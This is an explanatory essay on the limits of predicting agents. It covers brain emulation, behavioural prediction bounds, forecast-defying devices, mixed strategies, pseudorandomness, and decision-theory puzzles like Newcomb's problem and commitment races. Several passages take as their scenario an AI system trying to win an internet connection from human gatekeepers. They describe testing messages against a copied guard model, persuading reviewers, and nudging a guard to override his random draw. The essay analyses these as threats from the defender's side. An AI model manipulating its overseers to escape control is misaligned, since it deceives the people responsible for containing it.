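The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on the three things a brain copy requires: recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a working model built from both. Its findings for five species show that data quickly become scarce as brains get larger.

| Species | Activity recorded at once, neuron by neuron | Wiring mapped, synapse by synapse | Working models |
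|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About half the neurons | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Some basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Mostly single circuits |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole adult brain | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About a million neurons, roughly 1% | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
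| Human | Tiny regions, in patients | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Human-sized networks that copy nobody's wiring |

No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The recordings that come closest last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still, and most are too slow to detect each time a neuron fires.

The roundworm is a useful test case because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have known its wiring since 1986. Yet in 2023 AI Impacts wrote that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports that researchers have only recently begun to reproduce its behaviour, imperfectly and over a limited range. One reason it took so long is that a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, or which chemical signals change its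 effect. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passively recording neural activity often can't supply this information, so experimenters have to switch neurons on or off and see what happens.

Mapping neurons is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map, against about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost over $8 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced neurons. Better software has since greatly reduced this checking. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades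 away.

To map a brain's wiring at the level of synapses, researchers fix the brain with chemicals, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. The engineer would have to be dead, so she couldn't approve the connection. Scanners that work through the skull of a living person can't distinguish single neurons. To copy her while she is alive, a system would have to work mainly from what she says and does.

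### What behaviour alone reveals

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you ask it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it had no memory of it. The diary doesn't contain enough information to determine which of many possible brains wrote it.

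*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes this kind of limit precise. The paper is about predicting AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any agent that fits its assumptions. In its setup, the agent has a model of how its world works and chooses whatever it expects to have the best results. An observer sees the circumstances, the agent's decisions and the outcomes, but not the agent's model. The observer also knows that the agent is right about the effects of each decision in familiar conditions, and must predict what the agent will do when conditions change.

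In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows exactly how well each one works on ordinary patients, but it must now treat patients who also take a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The table shows two systems that agree about ordinary patients but have different beliefs about the drug. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the systems nor the observer can tell apart. Each entry lists the treatments that would work.

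| Patient type | Good blood pressure without the drug? | Without the drug (both systems) | With the drug, according to the first system | With the drug, according to the second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Both systems know this, so both prescribe B, and an observer could watch them treat such patients for years without finding any difference. With the drug, the first system expects B to work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, so it still prescribes B. The second expects A to work for 80% and B for 40%, so it switches to A.

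The observer's data do narrow the possibilities. Types 1 and 4 already have good blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them, and across these patients B gains an advantage of 0.2 (it works for type 1, a fifth of all patients, where A fails). For the other three fifths, the observer has never seen what happens when their blood pressure is good. At one extreme the agent believes that B would work for all of them and A for none, which adds 0.6 to B's advantage. At the other extreme it believes the reverse, which subtracts 0.6. So B's advantage in the agent's mind lies somewhere between

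0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues derive these bounds for this case. With no data, the range would be −1 to 1. The bounds still include both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observer can rule one out only if the advantage seen in the familiar cases is larger than the share of unfamiliar cases.

Bellot and colleagues also show that watching the agent in several different environments narrows the range. The range widens if the agent's beliefs about ordinary patients may be slightly wrong. With the amount of error in their example, the lower bound falls from −0.4 to −0.55. Past behaviour rules out nothing if the observer knows that conditions have changed but has no information about how, or if the agent's real goal might be unrelated to the outcome that the observer has been measuring.

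Ten years of the engineer's email would show how she responds to the kinds of messages people have sent her. If she has always refused requests like the system's, the system needs a message unlike those she has refused, and the less it resembles them, the less her past replies help predict her answer. Two models of her could predict the same reply to every email in the archive but different replies to the new message.

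These bounds describe what can be guaranteed from an agent's behaviour, but a system may act on forecasts that have no guarantee. The bounds also treat every model that fits the data as equally possible. A system that has read about millions of other people has evidence that some models of the engineer are far more plausible than others, which could greatly improve its forecasts. But it would still be predicting her from her resemblance to other people, without the copy of her that the emulation argument requires.

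### When the agent is software

A computer program has none of these protections. Anyone who has its files can copy them exactly, and can save and restore its complete state at any moment. An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. The weights and a fairly short program determine how the model responds. Many models pick their words partly at random, but whoever runs the copy can also set the random numbers. Aaronson remarks that even a program able to pass for human would look "crude and automaton-like" if you could read, trace and copy its code.

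A developer who holds a system's weights can emulate it even if it is far more capable than he is, just as a clerk could work out Deep Blue's moves by following its program. The system may understand people much better than the developer understands it and still have no copy of him. Access lets one agent copy another, and greater intelligence helps only where it provides a way to get access, for example by stealing files or building better scanners.

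It also matters whether a person or an AI model guards the connection. Suppose the engineer's company replaces her with a model whose weights are public, and has it approve or refuse requests. The system can then download a copy of the guard, without needing a brain scan, and test a hundred thousand messages on it, as in the original story. The guard will reply to those messages as the copy did, as long as the company runs it with the same instructions and settings as the copy.

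Still, a copy gives answers only for the inputs that someone tries. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, and a computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. Random testing also easily misses rare behaviour. If one message in a million makes a model do something dangerous, a test of 100,000 random messages has about a 90% chance of finding none of them. As the previous section explained, there is also no general method for working out from a program's code what it will do on every input.

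The developer has the model's rules and state, but not its future inputs. Once the model is in use, it will read web pages that nobody has written yet and talk to people whose questions depend on its earlier answers. To test it on exactly what it will meet, he would need copies of those people too. With a copy of the medical system, he could settle the question about treatments A and B in a minute by running the copy on the records of patients who take the drug, but only if he first thought to ask about the drug.

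## How a weaker agent can stay unpredictable

The emulation argument's third premise is that the copy's behaviour matches the original's, even if the original resists. A weaker agent can resist by doing something other than what was forecast, but only if it learns the forecast in time. It can also let its action depend on something the forecaster can't know, such as a coin toss. This requires no knowledge of the forecaster, but the protection it gives depends on the situation and may be small.

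### Defying the forecast

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When fed a forecast of which light it will flash, the box flashes the other one. The box is simple to build, yet no forecast fed to it can be right, even one from Laplace's all-knowing intellect. More computing power doesn't help, because the forecast is one of the causes of the flash. To work out what the box will do, the predictor first has to work out its own forecast, and the box will then flash the color it didn't forecast.

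Someone who keeps her forecast to herself does not have this problem. If she sees the word "green" go into the box, she knows the red light will flash.

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they fix the box's flash in advance, so it seems that a being who knew the laws and the state of the world could announce it. Ismael replies that nothing inside the universe could know enough. To be certain of a future event, a predictor would need to know every influence on it, and some of those influences may be so far away that even their light hasn't arrived yet. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, accept that determinism would let an observer outside the universe predict everything, but distinguish this from prediction by something inside it. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues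 that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. The emulation argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because an AI system doesn't need certainty about everything and nothing forces it to reveal its forecasts.

Even a published forecast of human behaviour can be right if people respond to it gradually. Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when she is ahead in the forecasts, so that her share of the vote is 70% minus 0.4 times the forecast share. A forecast of 60% would give her 46%, but a forecast of 50% would give her 50%. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate forecast exists whenever the result varies continuously with the forecast. No such forecast exists for the box, because its response jumps from one colour to the other.

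### Working out the forecast without seeing it

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a person could defy a forecast that nobody had shown him. Suppose the person wants above all to avoid being predicted, and has the same data and knowledge of psychology as the predictor. He can repeat the predictor's calculation, learn the prediction, and do something else. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is in some cases unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows.

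It doesn't help the predictor to foresee this and reverse its prediction, because the person can copy the whole calculation, however many reversals it includes, and defy the final prediction.

The following year, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden assumption in the argument. The predictor has to calculate what the person will do, including the person's own calculations, and the person has to calculate what the predictor will do. Scriven took it for granted that both could finish. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe this, and simple numbers show how it can fail. Say that the predictor needs at least 10 units of computation more than the person uses, and the person needs at least 1 unit more than the predictor uses. If P and A are the amounts available to the predictor and the person, both can finish only if

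P ≥ A + 10 and A ≥ P + 1.

Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 11, which is impossible, so the predictor and the person can't both finish. If the predictor finishes, it predicts correctly. If the person finishes, he can defy any prediction. If neither finishes, both are guessing.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor, some possible person could avoid being predicted by it, and that for any person, some possible predictor could predict him. Scriven needed the stronger claim that one person could escape every predictor. Lewis and Richardson also consider a person who can delay his choice until he has done all the calculating he needs. To escape an equally patient predictor, he would have to calculate forever, which they don't think is possible even in principle.

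Scriven's method gives the advantage to the agent with more computing power, and the emulation argument assumes that the AI system has far more. If it has 1,000 times the computing power of its opponents, they can't hope to defy its forecasts by recalculating them.

They also can't count on the system to tell them. Aaronson points out that a predictor, Alice, can write down what Bob will do, seal it in an envelope and let him open it afterwards. She could also use a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of an envelope. For example, she could add a long random string to her prediction, run the result through a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and publish the output, which doesn't let Bob read the prediction. When she later reveals the prediction and the string, he can repeat the computation and check that she hasn't changed either.

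An AI system would have no reason even to provide the envelope and would just act on its forecast. Its action might reveal the forecast, as when a guard sees an intruder's car turn towards the north entrance, and an agent who notices in time can still change plans. This would be harder for the engineer. She receives the message that the system predicts will work, but she could learn anything from this only if she knew that the system had a model of her.

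### Two computers that predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit, which applies however fast the computers are and doesn't rely on chaos or quantum mechanics. *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I* defines a physical computer as anything with a range of possible inputs and outputs, where each output consists of a question about the world and an answer. One computer can predict another if, for every yes-or-no question about the other's answer, it has some input that guarantees a correct reply. The main theorem shows that two computers can't both predict each other if they can be set up independently, meaning that every input to one can occur together with every input to the other.

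The proof is a version of the red and green box. We ask the first computer to predict whether the second will answer 0 or 1, and we ask the second for the opposite of what the first will answer. The first is right only if the two answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong, whatever programs they run.

*On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part II* adds a stricter kind of prediction that is closer to emulation. Computer A is "strongly predictable" to computer B if, for every input x that A could receive and every yes-or-no question about A's answer, B has an input that guarantees that A receives x and that B answers the question correctly. Wolpert compares this to a universal Turing machine running another machine's program.

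Two computers can never be strongly predictable to each other. The predicting computer's input must determine both the input the predicted computer receives and the question to answer about that computer, so it describes the state of the world more finely than the predicted computer's input does. If each computer could strongly predict the other, each one's input would have to describe the world more finely than the other's, which is impossible.

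These theorems allow one-way prediction. Wolpert gives an example of a computer that can predict another, and shows that if any two computers in a group can be set up independently of each other, at most one computer in the group can predict all the rest. In the emulation argument, the AI system has this kind of superiority over the engineer. The theorems imply that two rival AI systems can't both be sure to foresee everything the other does, but they don't rule out a system predicting the engineer when she has no hope of predicting it.

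The limit also concerns only guaranteed correctness, so a computer that fails on one specially constructed question may do very well on all the others. Wolpert leaves open how the results would change if we asked about the probability of error. A corollary is that no general-purpose control device can be infallible, but the task on which such a device fails might be one that nobody would ever want it to perform.

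### Letting a coin decide

Random choice doesn't depend on who has more computing power. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. If their choices match, the first player wins a penny from the second, and if they differ, the second wins a penny from the first. The first player therefore wants to predict the second. If she predicts correctly with probability p, her average gain per round is

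p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

At 55% accuracy she gains 0.10 of a penny per round, or about 100 pennies over 1,000 rounds. With perfect accuracy she would gain 1,000. But if her opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin each round, she is right about half the time and gains nothing on average. Even with a perfect copy of him, she could predict that he will toss the coin but not how it will land.

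A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such plans give both sides a guarantee in every two-player game with finitely many actions in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This is the minimax theorem. For each such game, there is a number v, the value of the game, with two properties:

- The first player has a mixed strategy that wins her at least v on average, whatever the second player does.
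- The second player has a mixed strategy that holds her average winnings to at most v, whatever she does.

The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy's exact probabilities, as long as he doesn't learn the result of the random draw before he acts. In matching pennies, v is 0 and each player's best strategy is to flip a fair coin.

The draw is secret only if the opponent can neither predict nor observe it. An ordinary coin follows the laws of mechanics, so a system with good enough cameras might work out the result before it lands. A quantum measurement is safer. Aaronson describes how experiments based on a theorem by the physicist John Bell can certify that bits are genuinely random. The test is a game between two devices that can't communicate. Each receives a random bit and replies with a bit. To win, their replies must differ if both received a 1 and agree otherwise. Devices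 whose answers are fixed in advance can win at most 75% of the time, while devices that share entangled quantum particles can win about 85%. A win rate well above 75% therefore shows that the answers didn't exist before the test, so nobody could have read them beforehand.

The user needs a few random bits to begin the test and must be sure that the devices aren't secretly communicating. If both conditions hold, even a guard who bought the equipment from his opponent could check it. Lewis and Richardson note that a quantum randomiser makes a person as unpredictable as anything else in nature.

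### What a random choice is worth

Randomizing can guarantee a weaker agent the value of the game, but that value may be low. Suppose a guard can watch only one of ten doors, and an intruder will try one of them. If the guard chooses by habit, an intruder with a perfect copy of him can predict his choice and never be caught. If the guard instead chooses by rolling a ten-sided die, he catches the intruder only 10% of the time, however clever the intruder is.

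No other strategy would guarantee the guard a better chance of catching the intruder. If he watched one door 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time, an intruder who knew this would use one of the others and get caught only 9% of the time. To do better than 10%, the guard has to change the conditions, such as the number of guards or doors. A second guard watching a different door would raise the chance to 20%, and if they also bricked up eight of the doors, the two of them could watch both remaining doors.

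The same die can help much more in a different situation. Suppose the engineer's company has ten people who could approve the AI system's internet connection. The system has perfect copies of all ten and has found a message that would persuade each one, but no message works on more than one person. If the company draws the reviewer's name at random after the message arrives, and allows only one attempt, the system succeeds 10% of the time. It would succeed every time if it knew who would read the message. But if a single message would persuade all ten reviewers, the random draw doesn't reduce the system's chance of success.

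Randomising a decision helps only when an opponent would gain by knowing your choice in advance, and otherwise it can do harm. If the engineer tossed a coin to decide whether to approve the request, the system would have a 50% chance of getting a connection, whereas a predictable refusal would give it none. RandomBlue, the chess player that moves at random, loses for a similar reason.

The minimax theorem also assumes that the game includes everything the players can do. If the building has a window that the guard has never thought of, the intruder may use it instead of a door. The guard's 10% guarantee doesn't cover that case, and a more capable opponent is more likely to find the window.

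### Random strategies for limited players

In a large game, the best mixed strategy might spread its probabilities over millions of actions, more than a weak player could store or carry out. Ingo Althöfer, and independently Richard Lipton and Neal Young, showed in 1994 that a short list is nearly as good. Let the payoffs run from 0 to 1, and let the opponent have m possible actions. There is then always a list of about

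ln m / (2ε²)

actions such that choosing from the list at random, with equal chances, guarantees an average within ε of the value of the game. (An action may appear on the list more than once.)

To prove this, suppose the agent draws k actions at random from its best mixed strategy and lists them. Against any one of the opponent's actions, the probability that the list's average payoff falls more than ε below the full strategy's expected payoff is at most e^(−2kε²). Since the opponent has m actions, the probability that the list falls short by more than ε against at least one of them is at most m × e^(−2kε²). Once k is larger than ln m / (2ε²), this bound is less than 1, so at least one list must come within ε of the full strategy's expected payoff, or exceed it, against every action.

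For example, suppose a customs service faces smugglers with a million possible routes, and wants to be within 0.05 of the best catch rate it could guarantee. It needs at most 2,764 inspection plans, from which it picks one at random each day. If the smugglers had a trillion routes, twice as many plans would be enough, so a stronger opponent gains very little simply by having more options. The service could even publish the list of plans, provided it kept each day's choice secret.

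But the result shows only that a good list exists, and the service still has to find one. The allowed loss of 0.05 could also be serious, since it might halve the service's catches if the best guaranteed catch rate were 10%. In 2003, Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta extended the idea to games in which both sides can gain or lose together. With n actions per player, there are lists of about 12 ln n / ε² entries from which each player can pick at random and expect a payoff within ε of that from a best reply to the other.

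Elchanan Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much larger a player must be to exploit a smaller one when they play the same game repeatedly. In his model, each player chooses a machine with a limited number of states, possibly at random. The machine's state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. He found that in zero-sum games, the larger machine has a lasting advantage only if its number of states grows exponentially with the smaller machine's. Otherwise the smaller player can get close to the value of the single game.

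Matching pennies shows why the gap has to be so large. The weaker player can toss a coin 100 times in advance and build a 100-state machine that plays the results on repeat. To exploit the repetition, the opponent has to remember the first 100 moves. There are 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible sequences, so the opponent needs at least that many states to tell them apart.

This protection is weaker than it sounds, because counting states makes the gap look larger than it would be for real computers. A memory of 100 bits has 2^100 possible states but takes up only about 13 bytes. Any phone could record the moves and start winning in round 101. A weaker player who has to reuse old coin tosses needs a sequence that is too long for the opponent to record or whose pattern the opponent can't find.

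### Randomness from a short secret

Cryptography can provide such a sequence with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random number, the seed, into a much longer string of bits. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no program that runs in a feasible amount of time can tell its output from real coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

A secure pseudorandom generator protects a player in matching pennies even though the seed completely determines its output. If an opponent could predict the next bit 55% of the time, we could use that opponent to test whether a long string of bits came from the generator or from coin tosses. We would count how often its predictions were right, and the score would be near 55% for the generator and near 50% for coin tosses. No feasible test can tell a secure generator's output from coin tosses, so no feasible opponent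 can predict its bits this well.

Using a longer seed takes the weaker player very little extra effort, but each added bit doubles the number of seeds an opponent would have to try. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Even if testing each one took a single operation, trying them all would take as much computation as 700 billion training runs of Grok 4's estimated size. Even a millionfold lead in computing power therefore makes almost no difference to an opponent searching for the seed.

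The protection works only if the seed is random and stays secret. An opponent who copies the weaker player's computer while it is running also gets the seed, and can then predict every later bit. So a pseudorandom generator doesn't protect an AI model whose complete state the opponent can copy, unless the model gets fresh random numbers from somewhere the opponent can't see.

The third assumption is mathematical. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1999 that secure generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical inputs. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Even if one-way functions do exist, particular generators could fail. A system far better than people at mathematics might find a shortcut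 they have missed, which would let it avoid trying all the seeds. Dice and quantum devices don't have this weakness, so a guard who needs only one random number a night should use those.

### People are bad at being random

This may not apply to people, because they are bad at choosing at random. Engineers at Bell Labs demonstrated this in the 1950s with machines that played matching pennies. David Hagelbarger's machine looked for patterns in its opponents' choices, such as a tendency to repeat a choice after winning. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against human players, or 53.3%, an average gain of about 0.065 of a penny per round. That lead is small, but against players tossing fair coins, one that large would occur less than once in ten billion tries.

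Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his choice between them. For each situation, it stored whether the player had then repeated or changed his choice on the last two occasions. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. When the engineers connected the two machines to play each other, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45.

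Shannon's machine was itself predictable. A player who kept track of its memory would know when it was about to bet on a pattern, and could win that round for certain by breaking the pattern. The next time the same situation came up, the machine would guess at random, so he would have an even chance. If he repeated what he had done the time before, the machine would have a new pattern to bet on, which he could break in turn. By alternating between breaking and repeating, he would win 75% of the rounds on average. So a system that exploits other people's habits can have habits of its own, and an opponent can exploit them without being smarter in general.

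A modern experiment got a similar result with a different game. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020), Lei Wang, Wenbin Huang and colleagues combined several simple models, each of which predicted a player's next move from a different number of previous moves. The program relied on whichever model had done best in recent rounds. Each of 52 people played 300 rounds against it, and it beat more than 95% of them. A moderate advantage in each round is enough to win most matches of that length, so this doesn't mean the program predicted 95% of their moves. Aaronson's program for predicting key presses also exploited patterns in people's choices.

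These experiments show that people shouldn't make up random choices in their heads. People can still act randomly by rolling a die, though following the result is harder than rolling. A guard who has rolled door 7 three nights in a row may feel that door 2 is overdue and go there instead. An AI system that is allowed to talk to him could encourage that feeling. If he overrides the die only when the result seems wrong to him, his choices become partly predictable again, so the company would do better to have a machine assign the door instead of letting him decide.

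### When learning changes the opponent

Opponents can be hard to predict even when neither is trying to be. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied two players who repeatedly play a version of matching pennies. At the start, small random amounts change each player's payoffs, and each player knows only their own payoffs. Both are perfectly rational, meaning that each chooses the best action given a forecast of the other's behaviour and improves that forecast by watching what the other does.

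Foster and Young proved that in some games of this kind, the players can't learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning method they use. For some positive fraction of the time, the forecast probability of an action is far from the true one.

Suppose one player's payoffs make heads and tails equally good for her only if her opponent plays heads with a probability of exactly 50.3%. If she forecasts 50.4%, one option is slightly better, and because she is rational she chooses it every time. An opponent who learned to predict this would change his play to exploit it. She would notice, revise her forecast and switch to the other option, making his prediction wrong. The players could settle down only if each happened to play the exact probability that kept the other indifferent, but that probability depends on payoffs they can't see.

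The theorem assumes that rational players adapt to each other and can learn only from each other's actions. Someone who always repeats a winning choice is easy to predict, as the Bell Labs machines showed. An AI system with a working copy of its opponent could read the hidden payoffs from the copy, so the theorem limits only systems that have to learn about people by watching them.

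## When predicting an opponent is a disadvantage

In matching pennies, a better forecast always helps because whatever one player gains, the other loses. In many other conflicts, both sides can lose. An accurate forecast may leave the forecaster choosing between a bad result and a worse one. An opponent who knows this can take advantage of it.

### Chicken

Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each entry in the table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

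| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the first driver has a perfect copy of the second and learns from it that he will go straight. She gets 1 if she swerves and 0 if she doesn't, so she swerves and he gets 4. If neither could predict the other, they might each swerve half the time. A quarter of their games would then end in a crash, but swerving and going straight would each give an average of 2, so neither driver would have a reason to change. Compared with that average, her perfect forecast halves her payoff and doubles his.

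Once he is going straight, she is better off knowing it. She loses because he knows she will foresee it, which makes going straight safe for him. If he thought she was an ordinary driver and swerved half the time out of habit, she would get 4 when he swerved and 1 when he didn't. That averages 2.5, compared with the 1 she gets when he knows about her foresight.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of advantage famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a bargainer can gain power by giving up the freedom to back down. In Chicken, a driver can do this by throwing his steering wheel out the window. Normally he has to make sure the other driver sees him do it. He doesn't have to if the other driver has a perfect copy of him, because the copy will show that he can't swerve, just as it would show if he were bluffing.

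Economists find the same advantage in markets where one firm moves first, called Stackelberg games. In a simple example, two firms with no costs sell a product whose price is 12 minus the total quantity they produce. If they choose quantities at the same time, each does best by producing 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm, the leader, instead commits to producing 6 and the other sees this, the follower's best reply is to produce 3. The price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The follower knows exactly what the leader will produce, but earns 7 less than when it had to choose without seeing the leader's quantity.

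*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human beats an AI agent that can fully simulate him. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because $1 is better than nothing.

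The human needs to know only that the agent predicts well and gives the most profitable reply. His advantage depends on the agent replying that way. If the agent wrote 5 regardless of its prediction, and the human knew this, his best number would also be 5.

### An agent that can run its predictor

Slepnev's game resembles a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original problem, a very accurate predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box. Otherwise, it has left the opaque box empty.

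According to causal decision theory, you should consider only what your choice can cause. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, so you should take both. According to evidential decision theory, you should also consider what your choice is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so you should take only one.

In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, which Gary Drescher described, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Its reasoning goes wrong like this:

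1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. The contents are now a known fact. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
3. The agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow steps 1 to 3 in outline, as the reader just has. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent leaves with $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor might have reasoned that people who take one box get rich, taken one box, and left with $1,000,000.

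An Alignment Forum post, *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, describes two formal versions of Newcomb's problem in which agent and predictor search for proofs about each other. One side has more computing power, and the other has stronger axioms, which let it prove that everything the first side can prove is true. When the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that taking one box leads to the million, so it takes one. When the agent has more computing power instead, it takes both and finds the opaque box empty. A commenter observed that in this second version the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both. On that reading, the agent does badly because it has no grounds to trust the predictor, and more computing power doesn't provide them.

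Many philosophers would still defend the agent. Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, even though almost everyone who takes one ends up much richer. But both sides agree that the agent ends up poorer, and that is enough for the emulation argument, because the agent has lost $999,000 compared with a simpler one even though it can predict its opponent perfectly.

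### Deciding before looking

One remedy is to choose a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what to do in each situation, and follow it whatever the forecast is. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code can predict it perfectly. The researcher builds a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. A system that decides only after the virus is out will pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the system's policy is never to pay, the researcher foresees that too and never releases the virus, so the researcher's ability to predict the system protects it.

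The system has to adopt the policy before the researcher copies its source code. Otherwise, by causal reasoning, the policy can't affect a prediction made from the old code, and the system still pays. An agent using updateless decision theory avoids this by treating its decision and the researcher's prediction as results of the same program, so the two must agree. Soares and Fallenstein think this is promising, but say nobody has a satisfactory account of what would happen if a program gave a different output from the one it does give. The agent that wrote 1 in Slepnev's game was following updateless decision theory, so the theory doesn't reliably protect a good predictor either.

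In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski has the agent choose a policy before it can work out what the predictor will do. This gives the right answer in Agent Simulates Predictor, but Demski calls it "just a dirty trick". Stopping early also leaves the agent knowing less about everything else, and it has to decide when to stop without knowing what it would have learned by continuing. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argues that updateless decision theory doesn't provide the tools for coordination between several agents. In Chicken, for example, a driver does very well by always going straight, unless the other driver does the same and they crash.

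No decision theory is safe against every predictor. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a powerful being that destroys any agent it judges to be using a particular decision theory. An agent using that theory can't save itself through any choice the theory recommends.

The forecaster could also refuse to compute the forecast. If the driver with the copy never runs it, and her opponent knows this, his plan to go straight no longer makes her swerve. But if he has already thrown out his steering wheel and she goes straight without looking, they crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an AI system should not simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the scheme might stop a small overlap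 between two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster.

Daniel Kokotajlo describes the danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. If the agent that commits first gets the better deal, both want to commit as early as possible, before thinking carefully about what to commit to. An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of a fair bargain, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying and they go to war.

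One objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight ruinous wars over them, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that a program can bind itself by altering its own code, which people can't do, and that other agents may find its commitments easier to believe. His argument applies to agents that consider only future consequences, which give in to credible threats unless they are worried about their reputation. Many people would resist out of anger or principle, and anyone who predicted this would have less reason to threaten them. Kokotajlo says he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

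### A predictor that makes money

A predictor can also have the advantage, even if it is often wrong. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and she and the buyer both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

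A buyer who follows causal decision theory reasons that the contents are already fixed. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one contains money. His probabilities for the two boxes therefore add up to at least 1, which means that at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. He expects a profit of at least

1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50,

and he buys it. But whichever box he takes, the seller probably predicted it and left it empty. Her average profit is

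$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

She could profit even if her predictions were right only 55% of the time, by putting in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, but she would make an average of about 5.5 cents per sale.

The buyer can even lose money for certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he can see that this will cost him $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

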